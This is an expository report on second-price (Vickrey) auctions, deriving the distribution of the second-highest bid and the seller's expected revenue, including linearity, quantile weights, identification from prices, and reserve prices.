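# The Distribution of the Second-Highest Bid and What a Seller Can Earn from an Auction

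## The second-price auction and the distribution of its price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. The bids are usually sealed, meaning that each bidder submits one figure without seeing the others. This is one of the four standard formats in auction theory, the part of economics that studies how bidding rules affect who wins and what they pay. Klemperer's (1999) survey, *Auction Theory*, describes the other three. In an ascending or English auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. In a descending or Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid.

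In a second-price auction, the seller receives the second-highest bid, no matter how much more the winner would have paid. This price varies from sale to sale because some sales attract keener bidders than others. What the seller can expect to earn therefore depends on the probability distribution of the second-highest bid, which describes how often that bid is low or high and what it averages. Given a description of how much individual bidders want the item, we can derive this distribution exactly using elementary probability.

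The theory begins with William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), he looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would work like the ascending auction and arrived at the second-price rule. Stamp dealers had used the rule earlier, although economists credited Vickrey with inventing it and many still call it the Vickrey auction. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traced it to Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, a firm that announced in 1893 that it would sell each lot for one to ten cents more than the second-highest bid. A collector of old stamp catalogues whom Lucking-Reiley consulted estimated that several hundred companies ran such sales by mail before Vickrey's article appeared. The dealers lacked an analysis of how people should bid under the rule and what price it yields on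 average.

### Why bidders bid what the item is worth to them

Suppose three people bid for a painting. Ann would pay at most 100 for it, Ben at most 70 and Cleo at most 40. These amounts are their *values*. If each bids their value, Ann wins and pays Ben's bid of 70, while Ben and Cleo pay nothing. The difference of 30 between Ann's value and the price is her *information rent*. She keeps it because the seller doesn't know her value and so can't ask her for 99.

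Ann cannot do better by bidding differently. If she bid 71 or 1,000, she would still win the painting for 70. If she bid below 70, Ben would win it and she would lose her gain of 30. Ben could win by bidding above 100, but he would then pay Ann's bid of 100 for a painting worth 70 to him.

The same reasoning works for any bidder and any numbers. Suppose a bidder values the item at v, and let p be the highest of the other bids. If this bidder wins, the price is p regardless of their own bid, so their bid determines only whether they win. Bidding below v changes the outcome only when p falls between that bid and v, and then the bidder misses a gain of v − p. Bidding above v changes the outcome only when p falls between v and that bid, and then the bidder overpays by p − v. So bidding v does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Game theorists call such a choice a *dominant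 strategy* (strictly, a weakly dominant one, since other bids sometimes do equally well).

In a first-price auction, a bid equal to one's value can never bring a gain, so bidders have to bid less than their value, and how much less depends on the competition. Vickrey worked out the case in which every value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some upper limit. With n bidders, each should bid the fraction (n − 1)/n of their value. If the upper limit and Ann's value were both 100, she would bid about 67 against two rivals, but she would need to know the number of rivals and the range of their values to work that out. Under the second-price rule she needs to know neither. Vickrey counted this among the rule's main advantages, because it saves bidders the effort of sizing up the market.

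Although truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the second-price auction has a continuum of equilibria, meaning combinations of bids from which no bidder gains by departing alone (Moreno, 2015, *Auctions*, lecture slides). If Ann always bids 1,000 and the others always bid zero, Ann wins for nothing, and neither rival can profit by outbidding her. But for Ben and Cleo, bidding zero is never better than bidding their values, and it would be worse if Ann ever bid low. The usual prediction, also used here, is that everyone bids truthfully.

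In an ascending auction the corresponding strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value and then drop out. Cleo leaves at 40 and Ben at 70, and Ann wins at about 70, as she does with sealed bids. Klemperer notes that this equivalence holds only if each bidder's value is private or there are just two bidders. If bidders are partly guessing at a value common to all of them, as oil companies do when they bid for a drilling lease, they learn something about it each time a competitor drops out, which they cannot do with sealed bids.

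### The assumptions, and three amounts that they make equal

Four assumptions hold from here on unless stated otherwise. Values are *private*, meaning each bidder knows their own value and would not revise it on learning what the others think. Values are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), so each is a separate draw from the same distribution. All parties are *risk-neutral*, so bidders care about their average gain and the seller about average revenue. The seller sets no *reserve price*, a minimum below which the item stays unsold. There are always at least two bidders, and their number n is fixed.

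Truthful bidding needs only some of these assumptions. The argument about p and v does not depend on the distribution of values, and it also holds for risk-averse bidders, who still want to win at prices below v and lose at prices above it. It does require bidders to act separately, because a ring of buyers can agree to hold the second bid down. It also requires an honest seller. Vickrey foresaw that a seller might slip in a false bid just under the top one, and suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids. The i.i.d. assumption is needed for the counting argument that gives the distribution of the price.

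Under these assumptions the second-highest *bid*, the second-highest *value* and the *price paid* are all the same number. Outside them they come apart:

- If Ben shades his bid to 60, the second-highest bid and the price are both 60, while the second-highest value remains 70.
- If the seller sets a reserve price of 80, the second-highest bid and the second-highest value are both 70, but Ann pays 80.
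- If the rules add a bid increment, the price is slightly above the second-highest bid. Lucking-Reiley quotes a New York dealer's catalogue of 1897 in which a bid of $10.00 beats one of $2.00 and pays $2.10. eBay's going price likewise equals the second-highest bid plus an increment, as LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains.

The bid increment is usually small enough to ignore. The reserve price and bid shading matter more, and we cover them in later sections. For now, we treat the price as the second-highest value and find its distribution.

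### The terms from probability

The *distribution function* F gives the probability F(x) that a bidder's value is at most x. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 (the uniform distribution), then F(70) = 0.7 and F(40) = 0.4. The *density* f is the slope of F, so the value lies in a narrow interval of width dx at x with probability f(x)dx. In the uniform example, the density is 1/100 throughout the range.

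The *mean* is the long-run average of many draws. It equals the integral of x·f(x), which weights each possible amount x by its density f(x). For amounts that cannot be negative, it also equals the integral of 1 − F(x), which is often quicker to compute.

A value's *quantile* is its rank in the distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a distribution without jumps, the quantile of x is F(x), so in the uniform example Ben's value of 70 has quantile 0.7. Under a different distribution, 70 may have a very high or very low quantile.

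The n values in one auction, sorted by size, are the *order statistics* of the sample. The highest is v(1) and the second-highest is v(2), so in the painting auction v(1) = 100 and v(2) = 70. Repeated values count separately, so if two bidders both have the value 100, then v(2) is also 100. Sources differ on whether to count from the top or the bottom. Brown University's *Order Statistics and Revenue Equivalence* (2025) counts from the top, as this report does. Athey and Haile's *Identification of Standard Auction Models* (2001) counts from the bottom, so the runner-up's value is the (n−1)th order statistic.

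### Deriving the distribution of the second-highest value

Let G1 and G2 be the distribution functions of v(1) and v(2). G1 is easy. The highest value is at most x only when all n values are, and since the draws are independent the probabilities multiply:

G1(x) = F(x)^n

For G2, the second-highest value is at most x exactly when at most one bidder has a value above x. Either no bidder does or exactly one does, and these two cases are mutually exclusive.

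- Nobody is above x. The probability is F(x)^n.
- Exactly one bidder is above x. A particular bidder is above x while all the others are at or below it with probability (1 − F(x))·F(x)^(n−1). Any of the n bidders could be the one above, so the total is n·(1 − F(x))·F(x)^(n−1).

Adding the two probabilities and collecting terms gives

G2(x) = n·F(x)^(n−1) − (n−1)·F(x)^n

We can check the formula by hand for three bidders with uniform values between 0 and 100. Each value is equally likely to be above or below 50, so there are eight equally likely patterns. The price is at most 50 in the one pattern where no value is above 50 and in the three where exactly one is, which gives a probability of 4/8. The formula gives the same result, 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.5. At x = 70 it gives 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.343 = 0.784, so more than three-quarters of such auctions would end at or below 70. A price of 70,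 like the one Ann paid, is therefore a rather good result for the seller. The highest value is at most 70 in only 34.3% of these auctions.

F(x)^(n−1), which is 0.49 here, is the probability that the highest value among one particular bidder's rivals is at most x, whether or not that bidder wins. Ann can use it to work out her chance of winning. The price is at most x when the n − 1 losers all have values at or below x, but F(x)^(n−1) is not the probability of that event. Using it as the distribution of the price would overstate the price, because in the auctions that Ann loses, her strongest rival is the winner, whose value nobody pays.

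Differentiating G2 gives its density:

g2(x) = n(n−1)·F(x)^(n−2)·(1 − F(x))·f(x)

Each factor corresponds to part of the event that the price is x. One bidder has a value at x (n − 1 other bidders remain, so there are n choices for this one, with density f), another has a value above x (n − 1 choices, probability 1 − F), and the remaining n − 2 have values below x. With two bidders the formula reduces to 2(1 − F)f, the density of the lower of two draws. With three bidders whose values are uniform on the range from 0 to 1, it is 6x(1 − x), which is symmetric and peaks at 1/2. As the number of bidders grows, the factor F^(n−2) shifts the peak to the right, and with ten uniform bidders it is at 8/9.

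G2 depends on x only through the quantile q = F(x), since it equals n·q^(n−1) − (n−1)·q^n. The quantile of the price therefore has the same distribution in every i.i.d. auction with n bidders whose values have a distribution without jumps. With five bidders, for example, the price falls below the median value with probability 6/32, or about 19%, for any such F. The shape of F matters only for converting the quantile into an amount of money.

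### What the price is on average

Take uniform values on the range from 0 to 1. Here F(x) = x and f(x) = 1, and the density of the price is n(n−1)·x^(n−2)·(1 − x), which is the expression Vickrey printed in the first appendix to his article. Multiplying by x and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

n(n−1)·[1/n − 1/(n+1)] = (n−1)/(n+1)

The average price is 1/3 with two bidders, 1/2 with three, and 9/11, or about 0.82, with ten. Brown University introduces this result by explaining that n random points divide the interval, on average, into n + 1 equal parts, with n − 1 of those parts below the second-highest point.

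Individual prices vary widely around that figure. Vickrey also derived the variance, 2(n−1)/((n+1)²(n+2)), which for three bidders gives a standard deviation of about 22 on the scale of 0 to 100. In a first-price auction with the same bidders, the mean price would also be 50, but the variance would be a third as large.

For a uniform distribution between any two limits a and b, the mean price is a + (b − a)(n−1)/(n+1). This formula does not hold for every continuous distribution on a bounded range, although a remark in the Brown notes is worded as though it did. For example, if F(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 1, high values are more common than low ones. With two bidders, the chance that the price exceeds x is then (1 − x²)², and the mean price is the integral of this chance from 0 to 1, which is 8/15, or about 0.53, compared with 0.33 in the uniform case.

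The exponential distribution with mean 1, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), is a useful contrast because it has no upper limit. Most values are modest, and a few are several times the average. The distribution is also *memoryless*, which shortens the calculation. If a bidder's value is known to be above 2, the excess over 2 is also exponential with mean 1.

Picture an ascending auction with n such bidders. The price starts at zero and climbs. The lowest of n exponential values averages 1/n, so the first bidder drops out, on average, when the price has climbed by that much. Because of memorylessness the n − 1 who remain are then in the position of fresh bidders starting from zero, and the price climbs by a further 1/(n−1) on average before the next one leaves. The last step comes when two bidders are left, and adds 1/2. At that point the runner-up leaves and the auction ends. The mean price is therefore

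1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For three bidders, integrating x against the density 6(1 − e^(−x))·e^(−2x) confirms that the expected price is 5/6. The winner's value exceeds the price by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1, regardless of the number of bidders.

To compare the two shapes fairly, stretch the uniform distribution to run from 0 to 2, so that both have mean 1.

| Number of bidders | Mean price, uniform on 0 to 2 | Mean price, exponential |
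|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.93 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 3.50 |

The seller earns more under the uniform distribution with up to five bidders, and more under the exponential with six or more. Extra bidders push the price towards the top of the distribution, which is 2 for the uniform, while the exponential has no upper limit. A seller who knows only what bidders would pay on average cannot tell which column applies.

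The mean price generally has to be computed by averaging the prices themselves, because it can differ from the value at the price-setting bidder's average rank. That average rank is (n−1)/(n+1) for every distribution without jumps. With two exponential bidders, it is 1/3, and the value at that rank is 0.41, but the mean price is 0.50. The two amounts are equal for the uniform distribution, where value rises linearly with rank.

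### When bidders differ

Some bidders predictably value the item more than others, so a museum and a private collector, for example, may draw their values from quite different distributions. If the draws are still independent, the earlier count still works, with a separate distribution function F_i for each bidder i. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, write the distribution function of the price as a sum of n products minus n − 1 times the product of all n functions. Each bidder contributes one product to the sum, that of all the other bidders' distribution functions. When all the F_i are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula.

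Suppose that three bidders bid at most x with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The three products that leave one bidder out are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.45, which add up to 0.73. The product of all three probabilities is 0.09, and twice that is 0.18. So the price is at most x with probability 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55.

With only two bidders, the formula is F_1 + F_2 − F_1·F_2. Vickrey analysed a lopsided case in which one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is a fixed number a in that range. For x below a, the price is at most x exactly when the uniform bidder's value is at most x, which has probability x. The price never exceeds a, so its mean is the integral of 1 − x from 0 to a, which is a − a²/2. If a is 0.8, the mean price is 0.48.

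### From the price back to the values

The formula for G2 gives the distribution of the price in terms of the distribution of bidders' values. Sellers often have the reverse problem, since they see prices and want to learn about values. In the i.i.d. model with a known number of bidders, each distribution determines the other.

This is because the function n·q^(n−1) − (n−1)·q^n equals 0 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, and its slope in between, n(n−1)·q^(n−2)·(1 − q), is positive, so it takes each value between 0 and 1 exactly once. If G2(x) is 0.784 in auctions with three bidders, the only q that fits is 0.7, so F(x) must be 0.7. Repeating this at every x recovers all of F. Athey and Haile's first theorem states that the price alone determines F, with no assumption about its shape. Until then, economists who estimated values from second-price or ascending auctions had first assumed a particular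 family of distributions. Tang and Wang prove a more general version that covers any rank and allows distributions with jumps.

With two bidders, the inversion has a closed form, F(x) = 1 − √(1 − G2(x)). Suppose the price is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then each bidder's value is 0 with probability 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293 and 1 with probability 0.707. The price is 1 only when both bidders have the value 1, which happens with probability 0.707² ≈ 0.5, as assumed.

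Inferring F from prices requires knowing the number of bidders. If half of all prices are at or below x, then F(x) is 0.293 with two bidders, 0.5 with three, 0.686 with five and 0.838 with ten. The same distribution of prices can come from a few bidders with high values or many bidders with lower values.

Recovering the distribution of bidders' values from prices also requires the i.i.d. assumption. In auctions with two bidders, prices spread uniformly between 0 and 1 could come from two independent bidders who each have F(x) = 1 − √(1 − x). They could also come from one bidder whose value is always 1 and another whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, because the second bidder's value is then always the price. The winner's value averages 5/6 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the two cases can't be distinguished from prices alone. For independent bidders with different distributions,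 Athey and Haile show that the value distributions can be recovered from prices and the winners' identities, provided that all the distributions are continuous and cover the same range.

Correlation between values is a more serious problem. Quint (2023), in the lecture series *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, notes that without independence, the distribution of one bidder's value, F, does not determine the distribution of the second-highest value. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that F is the same in each of the following cases and the price is the smaller of the two values. If the values are independent, the price averages 1/3. If they are always equal, it averages 1/2. If one value is always 1 minus the other, the price never exceeds 1/2 and averages 1/4.

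The distribution of the price also does not determine the joint distribution of the bidders' values. A price uniform on [0, 1] can come from two independent bidders whose values each have distribution function F(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), or from two bidders who always share the same uniformly distributed value. The winner's value exceeds the price by 1/3 on average in the first case and equals the price in the second.

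Athey and Haile prove that even the complete list of drop-out prices in an ascending auction does not determine the joint distribution of values, because the winner never reveals the price at which they would have stopped. Their proof moves a small amount of probability from outcomes in which the losers' values are all near 1 and the winner's is near 2 to outcomes in which the losers' values are still near 1 but the winner's is near 3. This leaves the distribution of every recorded bid unchanged.

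Bidders' values are correlated in some real auctions. Lots differ in ways that every bidder notices but the records omit, so all the bids on a good lot tend to be high together. *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values* (Aradillas-López, Gandhi and Quint, 2013) studied US Forest Service timber auctions and found that bidders' values were correlated even after controlling for many characteristics of each sale. Treating the values as independent substantially overstated both the seller's expected profit and the bidders' gains.

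## Why expected revenue is linear in this distribution

Suppose a dealer holds 60% of her auctions on weekdays, when the price averages 40, and the rest at weekends, when it averages 90. Her average price over all auctions is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60. Because expected revenue is *linear* in the distribution of the price, she can calculate this from the two averages and the shares alone, without knowing how many bidders come, how their values are distributed or whether those values are correlated.

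To define the term exactly, let A and B be two distribution functions for the price, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1. The *mixture* λA + (1 − λ)B is the distribution function of a price that comes from A with probability λ and from B otherwise. If R(A) is the expected revenue when the price has distribution A, linearity means that for every A, B and λ

R(λA + (1 − λ)B) = λR(A) + (1 − λ)R(B)

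The proof takes one step. Expected revenue is the mean of v(2), so

R(G2) = ∫ x dG2(x)

If G2 is the mixture, the probability of any small interval of prices is λ times its probability under A plus 1 − λ times its probability under B. The integral therefore splits into λ∫ x dA(x) and (1 − λ)∫ x dB(x), which are the two terms on the right-hand side.

The other formula for a mean, given earlier, turns this into

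R(G2) = ∫ (1 − G2(x)) dx, taken over all x from 0 upwards

Here 1 − G2(x) is the probability that the price exceeds x. These probabilities add up to the mean price, as an example with four auctions ending at 10, 40, 70 and 80 shows. All four prices include the first 10 units, three include the next 30, two include the 30 after that, and one includes the last 10. The average is therefore 10 × 1 + 30 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 50, the same as adding up the four prices and dividing by four.

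This tail integral shows directly what a change in the auction is worth. If better photographs raise the chance of exceeding x by one percentage point at every x between 40 and 60, they add 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 to the average price, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. With i.i.d. values, substituting the formula for G2 gives the version that Li, Lu and Ye (2019), in *Revenue Maximization with Imprecise Distribution*, use:

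R = ∫ (1 − n·F(x)^(n−1) + (n−1)·F(x)^n) dx

For three bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1, this is the integral of 1 − 3x² + 2x³, which is 1/2, as before.

### A seller who cares about more than the average

Linearity concerns average revenue, so it settles which auction a seller should prefer only if the seller cares about nothing but the average. Bojko, McAfee and colleagues (2024), in *Revenue Variance Minimization*, give an example where this matters. Two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. By Vickrey's formula, they bid half their values in a first-price auction. In an *all-pay* auction, where losers also pay their bids, a bidder of value v bids v²/2. These two formats and the second-price auction all bring in 1/3 on average, but the revenue varies much more in some than in others.

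Suppose the seller is risk-averse and gets utility √x from revenue x, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The last column below gives the certain payment this seller would find as good as running the auction.

| Format | Mean revenue | Standard deviation | Equivalent certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.284 |
| All-pay | 0.333 | 0.211 | 0.293 |
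| First-price | 0.333 | 0.118 | 0.320 |

The risk-averse seller ranks the first-price auction highest, while a seller who cares only about average revenue is indifferent. This result doesn't depend on the square root. *Auction Form Preferences of Risk-Averse Bid Takers* (Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf, 1998) shows that with risk-neutral bidders and independent information, every risk-averse seller prefers a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price to any other standard auction.

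With risk aversion of this kind, the seller's expected utility is still linear in the distribution. It equals ∫ u(x) dG2(x), where u is the utility function, and the proof above works for u(x) as well as for x. Hu, Matthews and Zou (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions*, write a risk-averse seller's payoff in this way, with extra terms for the reserve price. The dealer could still average over weekdays and weekends, but she would have to average utilities instead of prices.

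Other preferences do break linearity. *Ambiguity-averse* sellers are unsure which distribution the bidders' values follow, and judge an auction by its lowest expected revenue over all the distributions they consider possible. Suppose the bidders could be either collectors or investors, and one format would earn 1 from collectors and nothing from investors, while another would do the reverse. Each format has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them by a coin toss earns 1/2 on average from either group. The coin toss is therefore worth 1/2 to this seller, whereas under linearity it would be worth the average of the two formats, which is 0. *Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers* (2022) shows that these sellers, too, prefer the first-price auction to the second-price auction, if the distribution at the centre of their beliefs is i.i.d. and the bidders themselves are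 not ambiguity-averse. From here on, we assume the seller cares only about the average price.

### Why revenue is not linear in F

Linearity holds for mixtures of *prices*. It generally fails for mixtures of *bidders*, and confusing the two leads to wrong forecasts.

Suppose two bidders both have value 0 in half of auctions and both have value 1 in the other half. The price is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so expected revenue is 1/2. If each bidder's value is instead independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the price is 1 only when both have value 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so expected revenue is 1/4. A bidder picked at random has the same value distribution F in both cases, but expected revenue is twice as high in the first.

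In the i.i.d. model, F describes the second case. If all bidders have value 0, revenue is 0, and if all have value 1, revenue is 1. The F that gives 0 and 1 even odds is the half-and-half mixture of these two distributions, so linearity in F would require revenue of 1/2.

With more bidders, the error can go the other way. The table gives revenue when each bidder independently has value 1 with the probability at the top of the column, and 0 otherwise. If revenue were linear in F, it would equal that probability in every row.

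| Number of bidders | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With two bidders, revenue is always below the linear figure. With three, it is below at 25% and above at 75%, and with ten it is above in all three columns. The price is high only when at least two bidders have value 1. With only two bidders, the seller therefore earns more when the high-value bidders are in the same auction, as they are when whole auctions differ. With ten bidders, an auction that mixes the two types will usually contain at least two high-value bidders anyway, so concentrating them in half of the auctions puts many more in each than the two needed for a high price.

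The same thing happens with less extreme values. Suppose half of a seller's auctions attract bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, and the other half attract bidders with values uniform between 1 and 2. With two bidders in each auction, the mean prices are 1/3 and 4/3, so expected revenue per auction is 5/6. An analyst who pooled the data on all bidders would see values uniform between 0 and 2, treat them as i.i.d. and predict 2/3. With three bidders, the forecast would happen to be right, at 1. With five, it would be 4/3, but the true figure would be 7/6.

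Revenue is not linear in F because F appears as a power in the revenue formula. With two bidders the integrand is (1 − F(x))², which is convex in F, so the revenue from a mixture of distributions is at most the average of their separate revenues. With three or more bidders the integrand is concave where F is small and convex where F is large. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022) also observe, in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, that revenue is neither convex nor concave as a function of one bidder's distribution.

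Expected revenue is linear in the *joint* distribution of all the bidders' values, since it is the average of v(2), which those values determine. But a mixture of two i.i.d. auctions is generally not an i.i.d. auction. In the example with values of 0 and 1, seeing one bidder's value reveals the other's. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* that a seller who wants to know the least revenue i.i.d. bidders might bring in therefore cannot use linear programming, the standard way to find the worst case of a linear quantity.

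Second-price revenue has a parallel in the theory of choice under risk. The usual theory values a lottery by its expected utility, which is linear in probabilities but need not be linear in money. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a *dual* theory, in which the value of a lottery is linear in money but need not be linear in probabilities. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, note that second-price revenue depends on bidders' values in Yaari's way. With two bidders whose values are drawn from F, for example, the seller's expected revenue is the average of the lower of two draws from F. Someone who valued every lottery this way would be risk-averse, so a two-bidder seller never gains when values become more spread out around the same mean. If both bidders have value 1/2 for certain, the price is 1/2, and if their values are uniform between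 0 and 1, it averages 1/3. With ten bidders, the same spread raises the average price from 1/2 to 0.82.

### Linear again, in the values at each rank

Yaari's version of linearity is useful in its own right. As the derivation of G2 showed, the quantile of the price has the same distribution for every F without jumps. Call its distribution function S:

S(q) = n·q^(n−1) − (n−1)·q^n

Let F⁻¹(q) be the value at quantile q, so that F⁻¹(0.5) is the median value. If the price has quantile q, then the price is F⁻¹(q). Averaging over q with the density of S gives

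R = ∫ S′(q)·F⁻¹(q) dq, taken over q from 0 to 1, with S′(q) = n(n−1)·q^(n−2)·(1 − q)

The weights S′(q) depend only on n, and the value distribution enters the formula only through F⁻¹, to the first power, so expected revenue is linear in F⁻¹. The formula also holds when F has jumps, which make F⁻¹ flat in places. For example, if two bidders independently have value 0 or 1 with equal probability, then F⁻¹ is 0 up to q = 1/2 and 1 above it. Expected revenue is the integral of 2(1 − q) from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/4.

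Averaging two quantile functions means averaging the values at each rank, such as the two medians or the two ninetieth percentiles. For example, averaging uniform values between 0 and 1 with uniform values between 1 and 2 gives uniform values between 0.5 and 1.5. With two bidders, the expected revenue is 0.5 + 1/3 = 5/6, which is the average of the original distributions' expected revenues, 1/3 and 4/3. Pooling the two groups instead gave uniform values between 0 and 2, and expected revenue of 2/3.

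The weights add up to 1, since S rises from 0 to 1, and they show how much the value at each rank matters for expected revenue. With three or more bidders, the weight is zero at the bottom rank, because a value there is almost never the second-highest, and at the top rank, because a value there almost never has another above it. In between, the slope of S′ is n(n−1)·q^(n−3)·((n−2) − (n−1)q), so the weight rises until q = (n−2)/(n−1) and then falls. With two bidders, it falls steadily from 2 at the bottom rank to 0 at the top.

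| Number of bidders | Rank with the largest weight | Weight on the lower half of ranks | Weight on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 19% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1% | 26.4% |

The table gives the effect on the average price of any change in bidders' values that keeps the bidders in the same order. If the value of every bidder in the top tenth rose by 100, the average price would rise by 1 with two bidders and by 26.4 with ten. If every bidder's value rose by 100, the average price would rise by 100 regardless of the number of bidders.

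The peak also shows where a mistaken estimate of F does the most harm. Li and colleagues limit the error in a seller's estimate by the *earth mover's distance*, which for values on a line is the average gap between the true and estimated values at the same rank. They show that the most costly error for a second-price auction is confined to one band around rank (n−2)/(n−1), where all the estimated values are really at the bottom of the band. For three bidders with estimated values uniform between 0 and 1, and an average gap of 0.02, the band runs from about 0.37 to 0.57, and the error costs the seller 0.030. An error of the same size at the top, where all values estimated above 0.8 are really 0.8, costs only 0.007.

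The weights can also be derived from the bidders' chances of winning. A bidder of rank q wins with probability q^(n−1), which increases with q at the rate (n−1)·q^(n−2). The weight S′(q) is this rate times the number of bidders, n, and the share of bidders ranked above q, 1 − q. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris show that revenue is linear in these winning probabilities as well as in F⁻¹, a property that comes up again with Myerson's optimal auction.

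### What linearity buys

Because expected revenue is linear in G2, the number of bidders does not have to be fixed. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that 30% of auctions draw two bidders, 50% draw three and 20% draw ten. Bidders bid truthfully however many rivals they have, so the overall distribution of prices is a mixture of the distributions for two, three and ten bidders. The mean price with n bidders is (n−1)/(n+1), so expected revenue is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 9/11 ≈ 0.51. Putting the average number of bidders, 4.1, into the formula would overstate it at 0.61, because expected revenue is not linear in n.

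Linearity also narrows the search for the best or worst case. Suppose we want the distribution with the highest revenue in a set that contains every mixture of its members. A mixture's revenue is a weighted average of the revenues of the distributions it combines, so at least one of them does as well or better. We therefore need to check only the distributions that are not mixtures of others, called the set's *extreme points*. The extreme points of a triangle or a square are its corners. The general statement is Bauer's maximum principle, which also covers convex objectives but requires the set to be compact. This requirement rules out sets that approach a best case without containing it.

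This also answers the earlier question of how much a risk-averse seller can learn from the average price. Suppose prices lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/3. The seller's expected utility is linear in G2, so its minimum over the distributions with this mean occurs at an extreme point of that set. By a theorem that Gerhard Winkler published in 1988, each extreme point has at most two possible prices. The worst has a price of 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. For a seller with utility √x, this is as good as a certain payment of 0.11, while a price that is always 1/3 gives the upper limit of 0.33. Two bidders with uniform values give 0.284, which is nearer the upper limit.

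Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, found the extreme points of a set that comes up repeatedly in auction theory. It can be illustrated with three groups of bidders of equal size, with values 0, 3 and 9. Suppose the seller can move these values closer together without changing their order or their total. The new values must satisfy a condition called *majorization*: the highest group may not end up above 9, and the highest two groups together may not end up above 12. Values of 1, 4 and 7 are allowed, for example, and so are infinitely many others. But there are only four extreme points, and each comes from replacing the values of neighbouring groups with their average, or from leaving the values alone. With three bidders, the weights S′ add up to 7/27 for the lowest third of ranks, 13/27 for the middle third and 7/27 for the highest, which gives these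 revenues:

| Values of the three groups | What the seller has averaged | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 9 | Nothing | 3.78 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 9 | The lower two groups | 3.44 |
| 0, 6, 6 | The upper two groups | 4.44 |
| 4, 4, 4 | All three | 4.00 |

The best extreme point, 0, 6, 6, is therefore also the best allowed combination. The values 1, 4 and 7 are a weighted average of the first, third and fourth rows, with weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and their revenue, 4.00, is the same weighted average of the three rows' revenues.

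Kleiner and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any non-decreasing function of rank. Each extreme point equals the original function except on certain separate intervals, where it is constant at the original function's average there. The search must include every extreme point, because each is the only best choice for some set of weights. In the example, the second row would be the best choice if the middle group had a small enough weight.

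Which extreme point is best depends on how the weights S′ change with rank. If they rise throughout, it is best to leave the function alone, and if they fall throughout, it is best to average everything. If they rise in some places and fall in others, a procedure called *ironing* finds the intervals to average. With two bidders, the weights fall throughout. With three or more, they rise and then fall, so it is best to keep the lower values and average the top ones. A seller can do this averaging by controlling what bidders learn about the item, as a later section explains.

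All of this depends on working with the quantile function, F⁻¹. In a 2026 survey, also titled *Extreme Points and Majorization*, the same three economists discuss the seller's choice of what bidders learn. They remark that their method seems not to apply when the problem is written in terms of a distribution function of values, because revenue is then neither linear nor convex. Rewriting it in terms of the quantile function makes it a linear problem over the kind of set in the example.

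## Reserve prices and the role of the highest bid

Without a reserve price, expected revenue depends only on the distribution of the second-highest bid, and the highest bid determines only who wins. With a reserve, the highest bid also affects revenue. In the painting auction, where Ann's value is 100 and Ben's is 70, the seller earns 70 with any reserve up to 70. Between 70 and 100, Ann pays the reserve, so revenue rises with it. Above 100, nobody buys and revenue drops to zero. *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) plots the same shape for an advertising auction with bids of 1 and 2 dollars. The seller has to choose the reserve without knowing the highest bid, which is the point where revenue drops.

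### Expected revenue with a reserve

The tail integral from the previous section gives the average payment once we know the chance that the payment exceeds each amount x. Let r be the reserve price.

- For x below r, the payment exceeds x whenever there is a sale, because the winner pays at least r. A sale happens when the highest value reaches r, which has probability 1 − G1(r).
- For x at or above r, the payment exceeds x only when the second-highest value does, which has probability 1 − G2(x).

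The first probability applies over a stretch of length r, so

R(r) = r(1 − G1(r)) + ∫ (1 − G2(x)) dx, taken over x from r upwards

(If bidders' values can equal r exactly with positive probability, 1 − G1(r) becomes the probability that v(1) is at least r.)

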